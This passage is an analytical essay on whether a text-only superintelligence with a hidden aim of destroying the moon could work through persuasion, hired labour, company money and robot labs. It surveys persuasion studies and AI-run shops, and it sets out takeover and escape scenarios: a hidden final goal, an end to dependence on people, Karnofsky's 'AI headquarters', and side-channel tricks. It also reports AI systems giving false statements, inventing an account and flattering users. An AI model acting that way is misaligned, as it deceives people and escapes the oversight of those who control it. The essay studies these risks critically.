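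### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy proposals a third time, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and by then the conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

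In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42% of the effect remained after a month. If an effect shrank to 40% of its previous size every month, almost none of it would be left after ten months, so the 14% that remained in the later study suggests that the decline slows down. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and people.

Persuasion that fades is a small problem when the agent needs a person to act only once. If a supplier ships a furnace and regrets it months later, the agent still has the furnace. Fading is a much bigger problem when the agent needs an engineer to stay with a project for fifteen years.

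### Getting people to read

In the experiments, people were paid to take part in a conversation, whereas an agent on the internet has to attract readers itself. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) covers both reaching people and convincing them. In two experiments with over 10,000 Americans, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements, once people had seen either. The paper estimates that persuading one voter would cost 48 to 74 dollars with a chatbot and 100 dollars with ordinary campaigning. But campaigns can buy more advertising much more easily than they can get millions of people to talk to a chatbot about politics.

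David Rand, who worked on the 2025 experiments, gives the same warning in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The article describes getting people to engage with the bots as "a high bar to clear". Chen and colleagues tested older models than those that beat the debaters, so their comparison with advertising may be out of date. Getting people's attention doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

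Posts don't require a conversation but may be less effective. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues) found, in three experiments with 4,829 participants, that reading messages written by AI changed people's policy views. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that long exchanges and tailored messages worked no better than a single basic argument. The 2025 result probably deserves more weight because the study was large and the result appeared with two different models. Even if that result is right, a post has about two thirds of the effect of a conversation and can reach far more people.

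An agent that people already consult would have less trouble getting attention. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, for example to ask for advice on a business plan, so a chatbot doesn't have to buy their attention as a political campaign would.

#### Distrust and competition

Distrust of AI has so far done little to protect people from being persuaded by it. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots claim to be human and others say that they were AI, and this made no difference to how persuasive they were. But people might react very differently if they also knew that the AI wanted to destroy the moon.

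People can also learn to distrust a particular AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, they followed the adviser that was always wrong 48% of the time. Most people trusted the adviser from the start and became wary only when they saw it make mistakes.

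This result is partly good news for an agent that does honest engineering but hides its aim. An engineer who tests its valves soon finds out whether they work, and if they do, she has good reason to trust its next design. But she can't learn from those tests what the finished industry is for, so she could end up believing the agent's account of that purpose because its valves worked.

None of the persuasion experiments had anyone in the conversation arguing the opposite case. Outside an experiment, an agent's readers would also hear from colleagues, newspapers and perhaps other AI systems, and an opponent with an equally good system could produce just as many facts. How much this opposition would reduce the effect is unknown, but it is one reason to be careful about applying the results to a public controversy.

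### Three cases outside the laboratory

In October 2024, a crowd gathered in Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. *If Anyone Builds It* credits a language model with causing hundreds of people to turn up "without even trying". The AI wrote text about a parade, people published it, and readers decided to come. The crowd seems to have resulted from a mistake, so the case shows how little persuasion it takes to get people to do something they already enjoy. It doesn't show that the AI could have chosen what they did next, since it had no plan for the crowd and no way to direct it.

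If Anyone Builds It also mentions language models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. People had set up these AI agents and given them a way to contact others, and the guests chose to attend. This example is closer to what the moon agent would have to do, because the agents' text led to the result they were working towards. However, the guests gave up only some of their free time for something harmless.

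The third case had a larger effect. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, partly to replace it with one that flattered users less. Many users demanded it back, which surprised some of OpenAI's researchers, and the company restored it. Many people had valued their conversations with GPT-4o, partly because it flattered them. Users organised the campaign to bring it back, and there is no good evidence that the model intended this outcome. Some users may have asked it to help write their complaints, in which case it would have contributed to the campaign.

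People disagree about how worrying this is. Some think the model had gained a hold over vulnerable users. Others think many of those users had lost something useful or comforting and had every right to complain. Either view leaves open the troubling possibility that companies may end up keeping whichever models users are most attached to. Those models could stay in use despite attempts to retire them, even if none of them planned it.

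The campaign got a company to reverse a decision, which no one achieved in the persuasion experiments. But this was a triggered goal, since OpenAI still had the model and only had to switch it back on.

### Can people simply refuse?

A common reply to worries about persuasion is that people can always say no. Someone who has decided not to help can stop reading without having to win the argument. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a software project to accept harmful code, but vigilant people stopped it. The experiments also give the reply some support, since many people kept their opinions and others learned to ignore an adviser that misled them.

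Yudkowsky answers that deciding to refuse protects people only against the kind of persuasion they expect. He compares a superintelligence to a computer security expert who studies the brain as a system of parts and searches for any sequence of inputs that produces a useful result. The target might never notice an argument to resist. For example, they might become so sure they can refuse that they see no danger in continuing to talk, which could be all the superintelligence wanted at that point.

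Unguarded routes can involve ordinary work. An engineer who would never help to destroy the moon may gladly help to design a better drill. Her unwillingness to destroy the moon would make no difference, because nobody would ask her about it.

There is good experimental evidence for the weaker part of Yudkowsky's claim, that people often can't tell when someone is misleading them. Participants failed to notice false claims, and nearly half the time they accepted the advice of an assistant that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. There is no direct evidence for the stronger part, that a superintelligence could find a way to steer almost any particular person. People often cite Yudkowsky's wins in the AI-box role-plays as evidence, but the players published no transcripts.

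To steer a particular person, the agent also has to find out what works on them. A human mind may have many weaknesses, but an agent can't test thousands of messages on the same reader and erase their memory after each failure. Personal information helped only a little in the 2025 experiments. This is weak evidence against individually tailored manipulation, because the models received little more than a person's stated opinions and some facts such as age and political party. A system that had talked to someone every day for years would know much more.

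A refusal matters more when the agent can't replace the person who refuses. If one engineer in a thousand would help, an agent that reaches 100,000 engineers can recruit a hundred and ignore the rest, unless one of them reports it. But if only one company makes a machine the agent needs, its directors can hold up the whole project by refusing, and so can a government that controls the launch sites.

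### Persuading thousands of people over decades

Building an industry in space would probably take many thousands of people and several decades. No study has measured persuasion on that scale, and even research on repeated conversations has covered only weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults for four weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,400 Americans, in which those assigned to an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up with 47 people after about two weeks.

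A simple calculation shows how much is uncertain. Suppose that every conversation shifts a person's opinion by $A$ points, that a fraction $r$ of the shift is left when the next conversation takes place, and that the shifts add up. After many conversations, the total shift just after the latest one approaches

$$\frac{A}{1-r}.$$

With monthly conversations, $A=13$ and $r=0.4$, the limit is about 22 points, and the person nearly reaches it in four months. Another thirty years of conversations would only maintain the effect. But if the 1.9 points left at the ten-month follow-up never fade, monthly conversations would add about 23 points a year until the person agreed completely. The existing experiments can't show which is closer to the truth. Repeated conversations might also reinforce each other, or people might get bored and stop replying.

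The people who must be persuaded also change over time. If a project employs 10,000 people and a tenth of them leave each year, it must recruit 50,000 replacements over fifty years. Existing staff can do much of the recruiting and training, so the agent doesn't have to talk to everyone, but it loses some control over what newcomers believe. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns against overestimating anyone's control over the spread or effect of an idea. A movement that begins by wanting a lunar industry might want to protect the lunar landscape thirty years later.

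Secrecy would be very difficult if the staff knew the real goal. If each of 10,000 people had a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it, the chance that at least one did would be 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. The plan would therefore have to rely mostly on people who did not know the goal or did not object to it, and the public could still oppose it once somebody worked out the goal.

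Employers keep people working on projects they feel no enthusiasm for, mainly by paying them. An agent that could do the same wouldn't have to keep every worker persuaded for decades. It might need to persuade far fewer people, perhaps only those who decide how the money is spent.

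## Can text buy labour, goods and experiments?

A text-only system with money could order a pressure tank from a welder who knows nothing about the system's plans for the moon, just as a bricklayer can build a house without knowing who will live in it. Either worker needs a drawing, a wage and some confidence that he will be paid.

Contracts also help, because a supplier who loses interest halfway through a job still has to deliver or pay damages. But courts enforce contracts only between parties the law recognises, and payments have to come from somebody's account.

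Sellers of explosives and rocket engines also usually have to find out who is buying and why, and governments license launches. An agent could lie, but officials may check what it says. Paying people who don't know the goal should therefore work well for tanks, software and office rent, and less well for the parts of a lunar industry that governments control.

### From a message to a finished job

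| Step | What text can do | Where the law or a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Earn | Sell software, designs or advice, or ask for gifts | The income legally belongs to a person or company, who may owe tax on it |
| Hold funds | Give a bank instructions, or authorise a cryptocurrency transfer | Banks have to identify their customers. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key |
| Order | Compare prices, negotiate, fill in forms | The contract binds a person or company, and some goods need a licence |
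| Instruct | Send drawings, task lists and corrections | An employer has duties on wages, safety and tax |
| Check | Ask for photographs, receipts and measurements | Somebody or something at the site has to produce them |

An AI system generally cannot own property or make a contract in its own name. When it places an order, the law usually treats the order as coming from the person or company that operates it. A text-only system therefore needs to act under someone else's legal identity. One company may be enough, since it can hold accounts, sign leases and employ thousands of people.

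JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning, made forty years ago, that a company might one day lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Company law usually still requires the paperwork to name a human, but that person may leave every decision to the AI. This arrangement is fragile, because whoever legally controls the company's account can empty or close it, and has a reason to check what the company is doing if he could go to prison for it.

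Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle, because an agent that can run code could keep the secret key itself and pay without a bank. It would still have trouble buying a furnace, because few industrial suppliers accept cryptocurrency, and the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money generally check their customers' identities.

### Money raised by posting

In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, gave a language model an account on X under the name Truth Terminal. It posted crude jokes, musings about existence and requests for money. According to The Information, it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took an interest. In July he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted.

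Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that somebody launched a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT on 10 October and that the bot then endorsed it. About a week later the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* Part of that was GOAT, and selling a large amount at once would probably have lowered its price.

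Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that neither Ayrey nor the bot created the GOAT coin, contrary to a popular version of the story in which the AI launched it. Ayrey had set up the bitcoin wallet, and he could change the bot's code or shut the bot down at any moment. DL News quotes Andreessen describing his payment as a research grant to the bot "and its creator".

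It is less clear how independently the bot acted. In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey is firm that the bot wrote all its own posts, but Protos reports that he admitted it often relied on human discretion. Even if the bot did write the posts itself, a human received the money. Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity.

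The case shows that posts can attract a substantial sum without offering a product in return, but not that an agent could count on this. The money came from one rich reader who found the account amusing and from a speculative craze. Accounts that asked for money and received none would not have made the news.

### Shops run by AI

Truth Terminal only had to attract money, but running a shop also means spending it sensibly. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs employees filled the fridge and secretly posed as the wholesaler, and the email tool they gave the model couldn't send real emails.

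The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave away other goods when customers pressed it. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Newer models took over, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI as its manager helped much less. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

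Humans still approved every purchase in this phase, because Claudius had no access to a payment page. Staff also stopped it from breaking the law twice by pointing out the problem. It was willing to agree a fixed price for a large delivery of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tried the system in their newsroom, also quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

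Many of these mistakes are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them too eager to please, and even the newest model in the experiment is old by the standards of late 2026. The help the agent received with deliveries, approvals and payments is more relevant, since greater intelligence wouldn't give it hands or a bank account.

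#### An AI that employs people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in which an AI agent called Luna manages human staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. The company's two founders signed the lease and told Luna to make a profit. According to Blooloop, they also gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, internet access and a view through the security cameras.

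Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, sent them an enquiry and explained the job by phone. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Phone calls go slightly beyond text, but ordinary software can turn text into speech. Luna also chose the shop's stock, prices and opening hours. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

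This is one of the clearest examples of an AI system using written instructions to get a physical result from people it pays. The workers didn't need to care about the experiment to paint a wall. The agent could also see the shop through the cameras, so it didn't depend entirely on the workers' reports.

Luna still made mistakes at almost every step. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the stock problem, and KTVU mentions errors in the staff schedule. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of incidents, also reports that Luna made false statements and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

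Andon Labs has since used the same approach in cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that supervises agents handling purchasing, customers and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made the offer. Andon Labs had provided the business and built in protections for the workers.

Hiring people for ordinary jobs no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for an AI agent backed by a company. Luna's staff took their jobs knowing that their manager was an AI. They had a lease, a local company and two named founders to rely on if something went wrong, which an anonymous agent could not offer.

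### Hiring through a marketplace

An AI agent can try to hire people one task at a time through RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people to deliver things, take photographs or attend events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* dates the site's launch to 1 February 2026 and describes payment in cryptocurrency. Software can post a job without a person filling in a form.

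Willing workers were easy to find. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Half of the listings had at least 29 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker.

There is much less evidence of completed work. Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker in any of the advertised places. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site around the same time "didn't make a single cent".

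It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had come through the routes meant for software, but this is only a rough guide, because humans can use those routes too and AI systems can use the ordinary website. The site's own labels were no help in February, when it labelled the poster as human in 300 of the listings, including all 99 from the software routes.

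The labels had changed by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. All but one came from RentAHuman, which was designed for AI employers but seems to have had mostly human ones. Posters labelled as human accounted for 676 listings, and posters labelled as agents or bots accounted for 72, under only 20 names. Over half of the listings, 404, were already cancelled.

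The listings suggest how a remote employer can check the work. About 37% asked for a photograph and 27% for a video. Among listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 57% asked for a photograph, compared with 35% of those labelled as human, and 75% required physical action, compared with 45%. YeckehZaare treats these differences as hypotheses because so few posters were behind the 72 listings. A worker's photograph has the same weakness as the builder's photographs of the house built by letter.

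The three-person company's profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator also mentions an "AI-managed laundromat", but this is the company's own description of an experiment. Humans built the marketplace and its payment system, and most of the posters seem to have been human too. A service like this could be very useful to an agent that needs a photograph of a building site, but it would not be nearly enough to hire a team that can design a lunar furnace. Andreessen's $50,000 would pay for 2,000 tasks at $25 each, or a few months of one good engineer's time.

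### Buying experiments

An agent that designs new machines also needs measurements, and some laboratories already accept orders for experiments as text. In a cloud laboratory, a customer specifies an experiment through software, robots carry it out, and the laboratory sends back the data.

OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a laboratory of this kind run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein more cheaply, using ingredients taken from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next set. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds.

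*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the lab cut the cost of a protein by 40% compared with the best previous method, to $422 a gram, and made 27% more of it per litre. With access to a computer, a web browser and relevant research papers, GPT-5 took three rounds to set a new record for low cost. The work took six months with minimal human intervention, according to R&D World.

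Here the model's text led to thousands of physical experiments without anyone having to be persuaded to run each one. An automatic check made sure the designs were complete enough for the robots to carry out. But OpenAI and Ginkgo had agreed on the project beforehand, and Ginkgo supplied the robots and laboratory. A stranger who asked for 36,000 experiments would have to pay for them, and the laboratory could refuse.

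The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says the results are measurable but the limitations are significant. The reported costs are for a standard test protein. The robots could make thousands of tiny mixtures at once and measure each one by how brightly it glowed, but the model had to wait for each round to finish, so it had only five chances to change its approach in response to new results.

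Few of the experiments needed for a lunar industry would be that convenient. Nobody can test 6,000 rocket engines in a round. This approach might suit a new alloy quite well, since a machine could make many small samples and measure their strength. But it would work very badly for a mining robot that has to run for ten years in abrasive dust, because accelerated tests could replace only some of the waiting.

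### What written instructions leave out

Robots in a cloud laboratory can follow text because engineers have already turned the handwork into movements that a machine can repeat. When people do the work, they often need skills that the instructions don't mention. These can include tacit knowledge, which someone can use but has difficulty putting into words, such as how a good weld looks while the metal is still liquid.

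In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins described how several British laboratories tried to copy a new type of gas laser. None of them built a working one from published articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one.

This counts against the idea that an agent could post a design and wait for strangers to build it. It is weaker evidence against an agent that can answer questions, because some of the missing knowledge passed between the laser builders in conversation. The inventors of the laser also had nobody to teach them how to make the first one, and learned by trying. Video can show movements that are hard to describe, although a text-only system would have to rely on videos other people had made.

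#### A trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial tested how far AI advice could make up for a lack of laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory to complete a series of practical tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

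The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence.

People with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. 69% of them succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

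The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Participants also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Later models may give better instruction. The participants' inexperience was probably a problem too, since a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

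In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that AI advice helps more with the part of the work done on a screen.

Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports the reply that video can convey some tacit knowledge. People could also try each task as often as they liked, and many learned to grow cells this way without a teacher. But about 95% of the people who had video, repetition and AI advice still could not finish the sequence in eight weeks.

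An employer can get around some of this by hiring more people. If about 6% of novices succeed, an agent that pays 50 of them can expect three successes, and could then ask those three to teach others. That would require a lot of laboratory space. It would usually be simpler to hire somebody who already has the skill, which is how ordinary companies deal with tacit knowledge.

Hiring experts doesn't help as much when nobody has the skill yet. No engineer has run a factory on the moon that makes its own microchips. Experts in chips, vacuum and mining would have much less to learn than novices, but they would still have to learn it by building machines that fail, and somebody would have to pay for those machines.

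### From a shop to a space programme

Andon Market, a small shop, is among the largest physical results of AI-run business so far. The figures below for larger organisations are approximate, and the historical sums are not adjusted for inflation.

| Organisation | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | $100,000 to start | A few shop staff, and some gig workers |
| A large supermarket | Tens of millions of dollars in sales a year | Often a hundred or more |
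| The Manhattan Project | 2 billion dollars in total | 130,000 at its peak |
| The Apollo moon programme | 25 billion dollars in total | 400,000 at its peak |

Apollo cost 250,000 times as much as Andon Market's starting budget, a gap of about 18 doublings. An AI-run business that doubled every year could in principle close that gap in 18 years. But Andon Market had not shown that it could make a profit at its present size, and growth alone would not turn a shop that sells candles into an engineering company.

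A superintelligence could grow faster by selling software, which costs almost nothing to copy and needs no warehouse. It could also offer to manage a company that already has 10,000 employees, which would skip most of the doublings. The owners might be delighted with the results and give it more to manage. That would also be a form of persuasion, though much of it would come from the company's financial results.

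Larger spending draws more scrutiny. A person can often spend a few thousand dollars without giving a reason, but auditors, lenders and tax inspectors usually examine a company that spends billions, and some journalists probably do too. An agent with a lawful, profitable business could pass these checks for years, as long as its spending made sense for the company's stated purpose, such as building a lunar mine.

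## Could it get from words to an industry in space?

A text-only system that wanted to destroy the moon could begin by helping a company mine it. The company would have customers, licences and a respectable purpose, but it would still be far from destroying the moon. At least seven layers lie between the system's first message and that outcome.

| Layer | What has to happen | Does it exist in 2026? | Who could stop it |
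|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Some people read the text and decide to help | Yes | Each reader, and anyone they tell |
| Organisations | A company or public agency employs people and holds licences | Yes | Directors, courts and regulators |
| Money | Customers, investors or taxpayers pay for decades | Yes, for ordinary space projects | Whoever is paying |
| Launch and robotics | Rockets deliver machines that can work on the moon | Rockets do, but the machines are mostly single landers and rovers | Governments that license launches |
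| Self-replicating industry | Machines make nearly all of their own parts | No | Suppliers of the missing parts, and whoever controls the software |
| Energy | Collectors around the Sun gather enough power | No | Anyone who can reach the collectors |
| Disruption | Machines throw the rock away so fast that it never falls back together | No | Perhaps nobody |

The agent can get through the first three layers only by acting through people. Being limited to text is a handicap there because most steps have to wait until somebody agrees to them. In the fourth layer, once robots on the moon carry out the agent's commands without needing anyone's approval, the agent is no longer text-only in any useful sense, even if its commands are text.

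The restriction to text can therefore delay or prevent the first four layers, but it makes no difference to the last three. Even in the early layers, a single humanoid robot would help the agent little, because it would add one worker to a project that needs thousands. An agent that already controlled an automated factory would have a much better start.

### If people build it willingly

People might build most of this industry for its metal, oxygen and power, and the agent could be honest about everything except its final goal. The moon could be destroyed without anyone deciding to destroy it. If the industry sent rock into orbit to build solar collectors, and people kept buying the power, the same work would eventually take the moon apart if it continued for long enough. Hardly anyone would object to removing the first billion tonnes, which is about one part in 70 billion of the moon. People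 might not argue about where to stop until the industry was enormous and many of them depended on it.

This route would be public from the beginning, although most of what the public saw would look like ordinary business. It would take about seventy years, with Metzger and colleagues' twenty years of bootstrapping followed by 51 years of yearly doubling. Waste heat could stretch the work to more than two centuries. The United States has had thirteen presidents in the past seventy years. At that rate, the project would have to outlast twelve changes of president, and if each new president had a 5% chance of cancelling it, it would have about a 54% chance of surviving them all. Other governments, investors and the staff could also end it.

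The people who supply parts could also stop it. As long as microchips and bearings come from Earth, the industry will stop growing soon after deliveries stop. Suppliers lose that power once the factory can make all its own parts, which is also what allows it to grow quickly. Engineers who made this possible would therefore give up people's best means of stopping the industry, probably without thinking of it that way. They could keep that control by continuing to make the chips on Earth, but the industry would grow more slowly.

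### If the agent stops depending on people

An agent that no longer needed people could ignore what they thought of its purpose. To reach that point, it would need machines to do everything people had done for it, including generating electricity and repairing the computers it ran on.

It might try to build those machines in secret from the start, or it might let people build the industry willingly and take control once the industry no longer needed deliveries from Earth. The second version seems more plausible, because people would supply the launches, the money and decades of testing. At that point, the agent would need only a copy of itself on the moon or access to the software there.

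An industry on the moon could not stay secret for long. A one-megawatt plant whose collectors turn a third of full sunlight into power needs about 2,200 square metres of collectors, a square 47 metres on a side. Cameras in lunar orbit have photographed much smaller details, about half a metre across. If the power doubled every year and all the collectors stood together on the near side, they would form a patch 2 kilometres wide after ten or eleven years, large enough to see with a good amateur telescope. After 21 or 22 years the patch would be 90 kilometres wide and visible without a telescope, almost thirty years before the industry had delivered enough energy to destroy the moon. Spacecraft could still see an industry on the far side, which is hidden from Earth.

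Opponents might see the industry and still be unable to stop it. After about 24 years of yearly doubling, it would use more power than all of humanity does now. Even if an attack destroyed 99.9% of the machines, the industry would be back to its old size in ten years, provided the rest could still copy themselves. Opponents can stop it before closure just by cutting off its supply of parts. After that, they would have to find every surviving machine or take over the software that runs them all.

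### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could overpower humanity through the internet, even if they were no cleverer than people. He imagines a system, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

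$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

Whoever trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts that at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. He thinks we should worry about them as we would about an equally large and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

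People could still switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects this would hinder the AI systems but not save us, because they could look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely. Human allies might rent it in their own names. He thinks a world in which people run very few such systems would be dangerous too, because any one that got free could rent idle computers and multiply.

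The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train the system than to run one copy. If each copy took ten times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be about 30 million, which is still 75 times the peak workforce of the Apollo programme. The argument that thought would be plentiful is therefore quite robust. Critics answer that no organisation knows how to absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in a year. That difficulty seems smaller for copies of one system, which could manage each other, but they would still have to avoid duplicating work.

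These workers could design the lunar factory, negotiate its contracts and write its software, but they couldn't do physical work such as welding, so somebody else would have to build the first one. Karnofsky also considers a different goal, defeating humanity. Achieving it would remove nearly everyone who could stop the AI systems, but it wouldn't give them any more machinery on the moon. Winning early could even set them back, because people run the power stations and chip factories that their computers depend on.

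Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems are hostile and work together. This is fair because he is asking what would happen in that case, and the moon question makes a similar assumption about one agent. The assumption matters more when the world contains many systems with different goals.

### What cleverness has done under restrictions

Human researchers have read a device's secret encryption key by pointing a video camera at a power light. Yudkowsky argues from this example in his quiz show, where a sceptical contestant calls it obviously impossible for a superintelligence. The processor's use of power varies slightly with the key, and so does the brightness of the light. A video camera scans each frame line by line, so it can measure the light far more often than sixty times a second. The researchers recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the light on a pair of speakers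 plugged into the same USB hub.

Yudkowsky argues that people often call something impossible when they have merely failed to think of a way to do it. For example, a program can change parts of a computer's memory that it has no permission to touch, by rapidly reading neighbouring parts in a pattern that electrically disturbs the protected ones. A computer with no wireless equipment can also send a radio signal to a modified phone nearby by timing its memory accesses.

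These examples are good evidence against confident claims that a restriction leaves no way out. They are weaker evidence about the moon, because in each case the machinery already existed and the researchers could repeat their attempts as often as they liked. In the quiz show, the contestant who is usually right also accepts a firm limit, saying that even a superintelligence could not cross space much faster than light. The moon's binding energy is the same kind of limit, and methods like the one using a power light cannot reduce it.

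#### Factories that grow on trees

Another quiz question is how small a solar-powered factory can be if it must build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The sceptic guesses ten metres on a side and doubts that anyone could build it. Yudkowsky answers that a tree is such a factory, and so is an alga, a microscopic plant-like organism. The smallest algae are little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the fastest-growing algae double in about six hours. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes, but he excludes them because they feed on compounds that other organisms have made.

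Algae show that complete closure, the main doubt about a lunar factory, is physically possible. They also show that the instructions can be short. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters from an alphabet of four, or 9.2 million bits, roughly the information in fifteen long books. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that an artificial replicator would probably take far fewer bits to specify than an artificial intelligence. Part of its evidence is that the simplest self-copying programs need only 16 to 808 bits. But those programs run inside a computer that somebody else built, just as a genome needs a cell to read it.

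Algae would not survive on the moon, and machines made of similar materials would soon run short of carbon. Carbon makes up about half of an alga's dry weight but only about one ten-thousandth of lunar soil, so making a kilogram of such a machine would use up the carbon in about 5,000 kilograms of soil. By the earlier calculation, the moon can supply an industry of the necessary size only if each kilogram of machinery needs the scarcest element from less than about 460 kilograms of soil. Lighter machines or carbon from asteroids could ease the shortage. Machines that doubled every six hours would also still have the problem of waste heat.

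Yudkowsky has proposed a short route to artificial machines of this kind. An AI system with internet access would email designs to firms that make biological molecules to order, and an unsuspecting person would help turn the products into very small machines that can build better ones. Nobody involved would need to know the purpose. If this worked, the system could skip most of the organisations, money and staff that the willing route requires.

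### Experiments take time

The usual objection to the short route is that nobody, however intelligent, can design such machines without experiments. Today's laboratories have measured very little about how artificial molecular machines behave, so the agent would need data that don't exist. To get them, good laboratories would have to make prototypes and report exactly how they failed. A single email with a finished design is therefore very unlikely to work.

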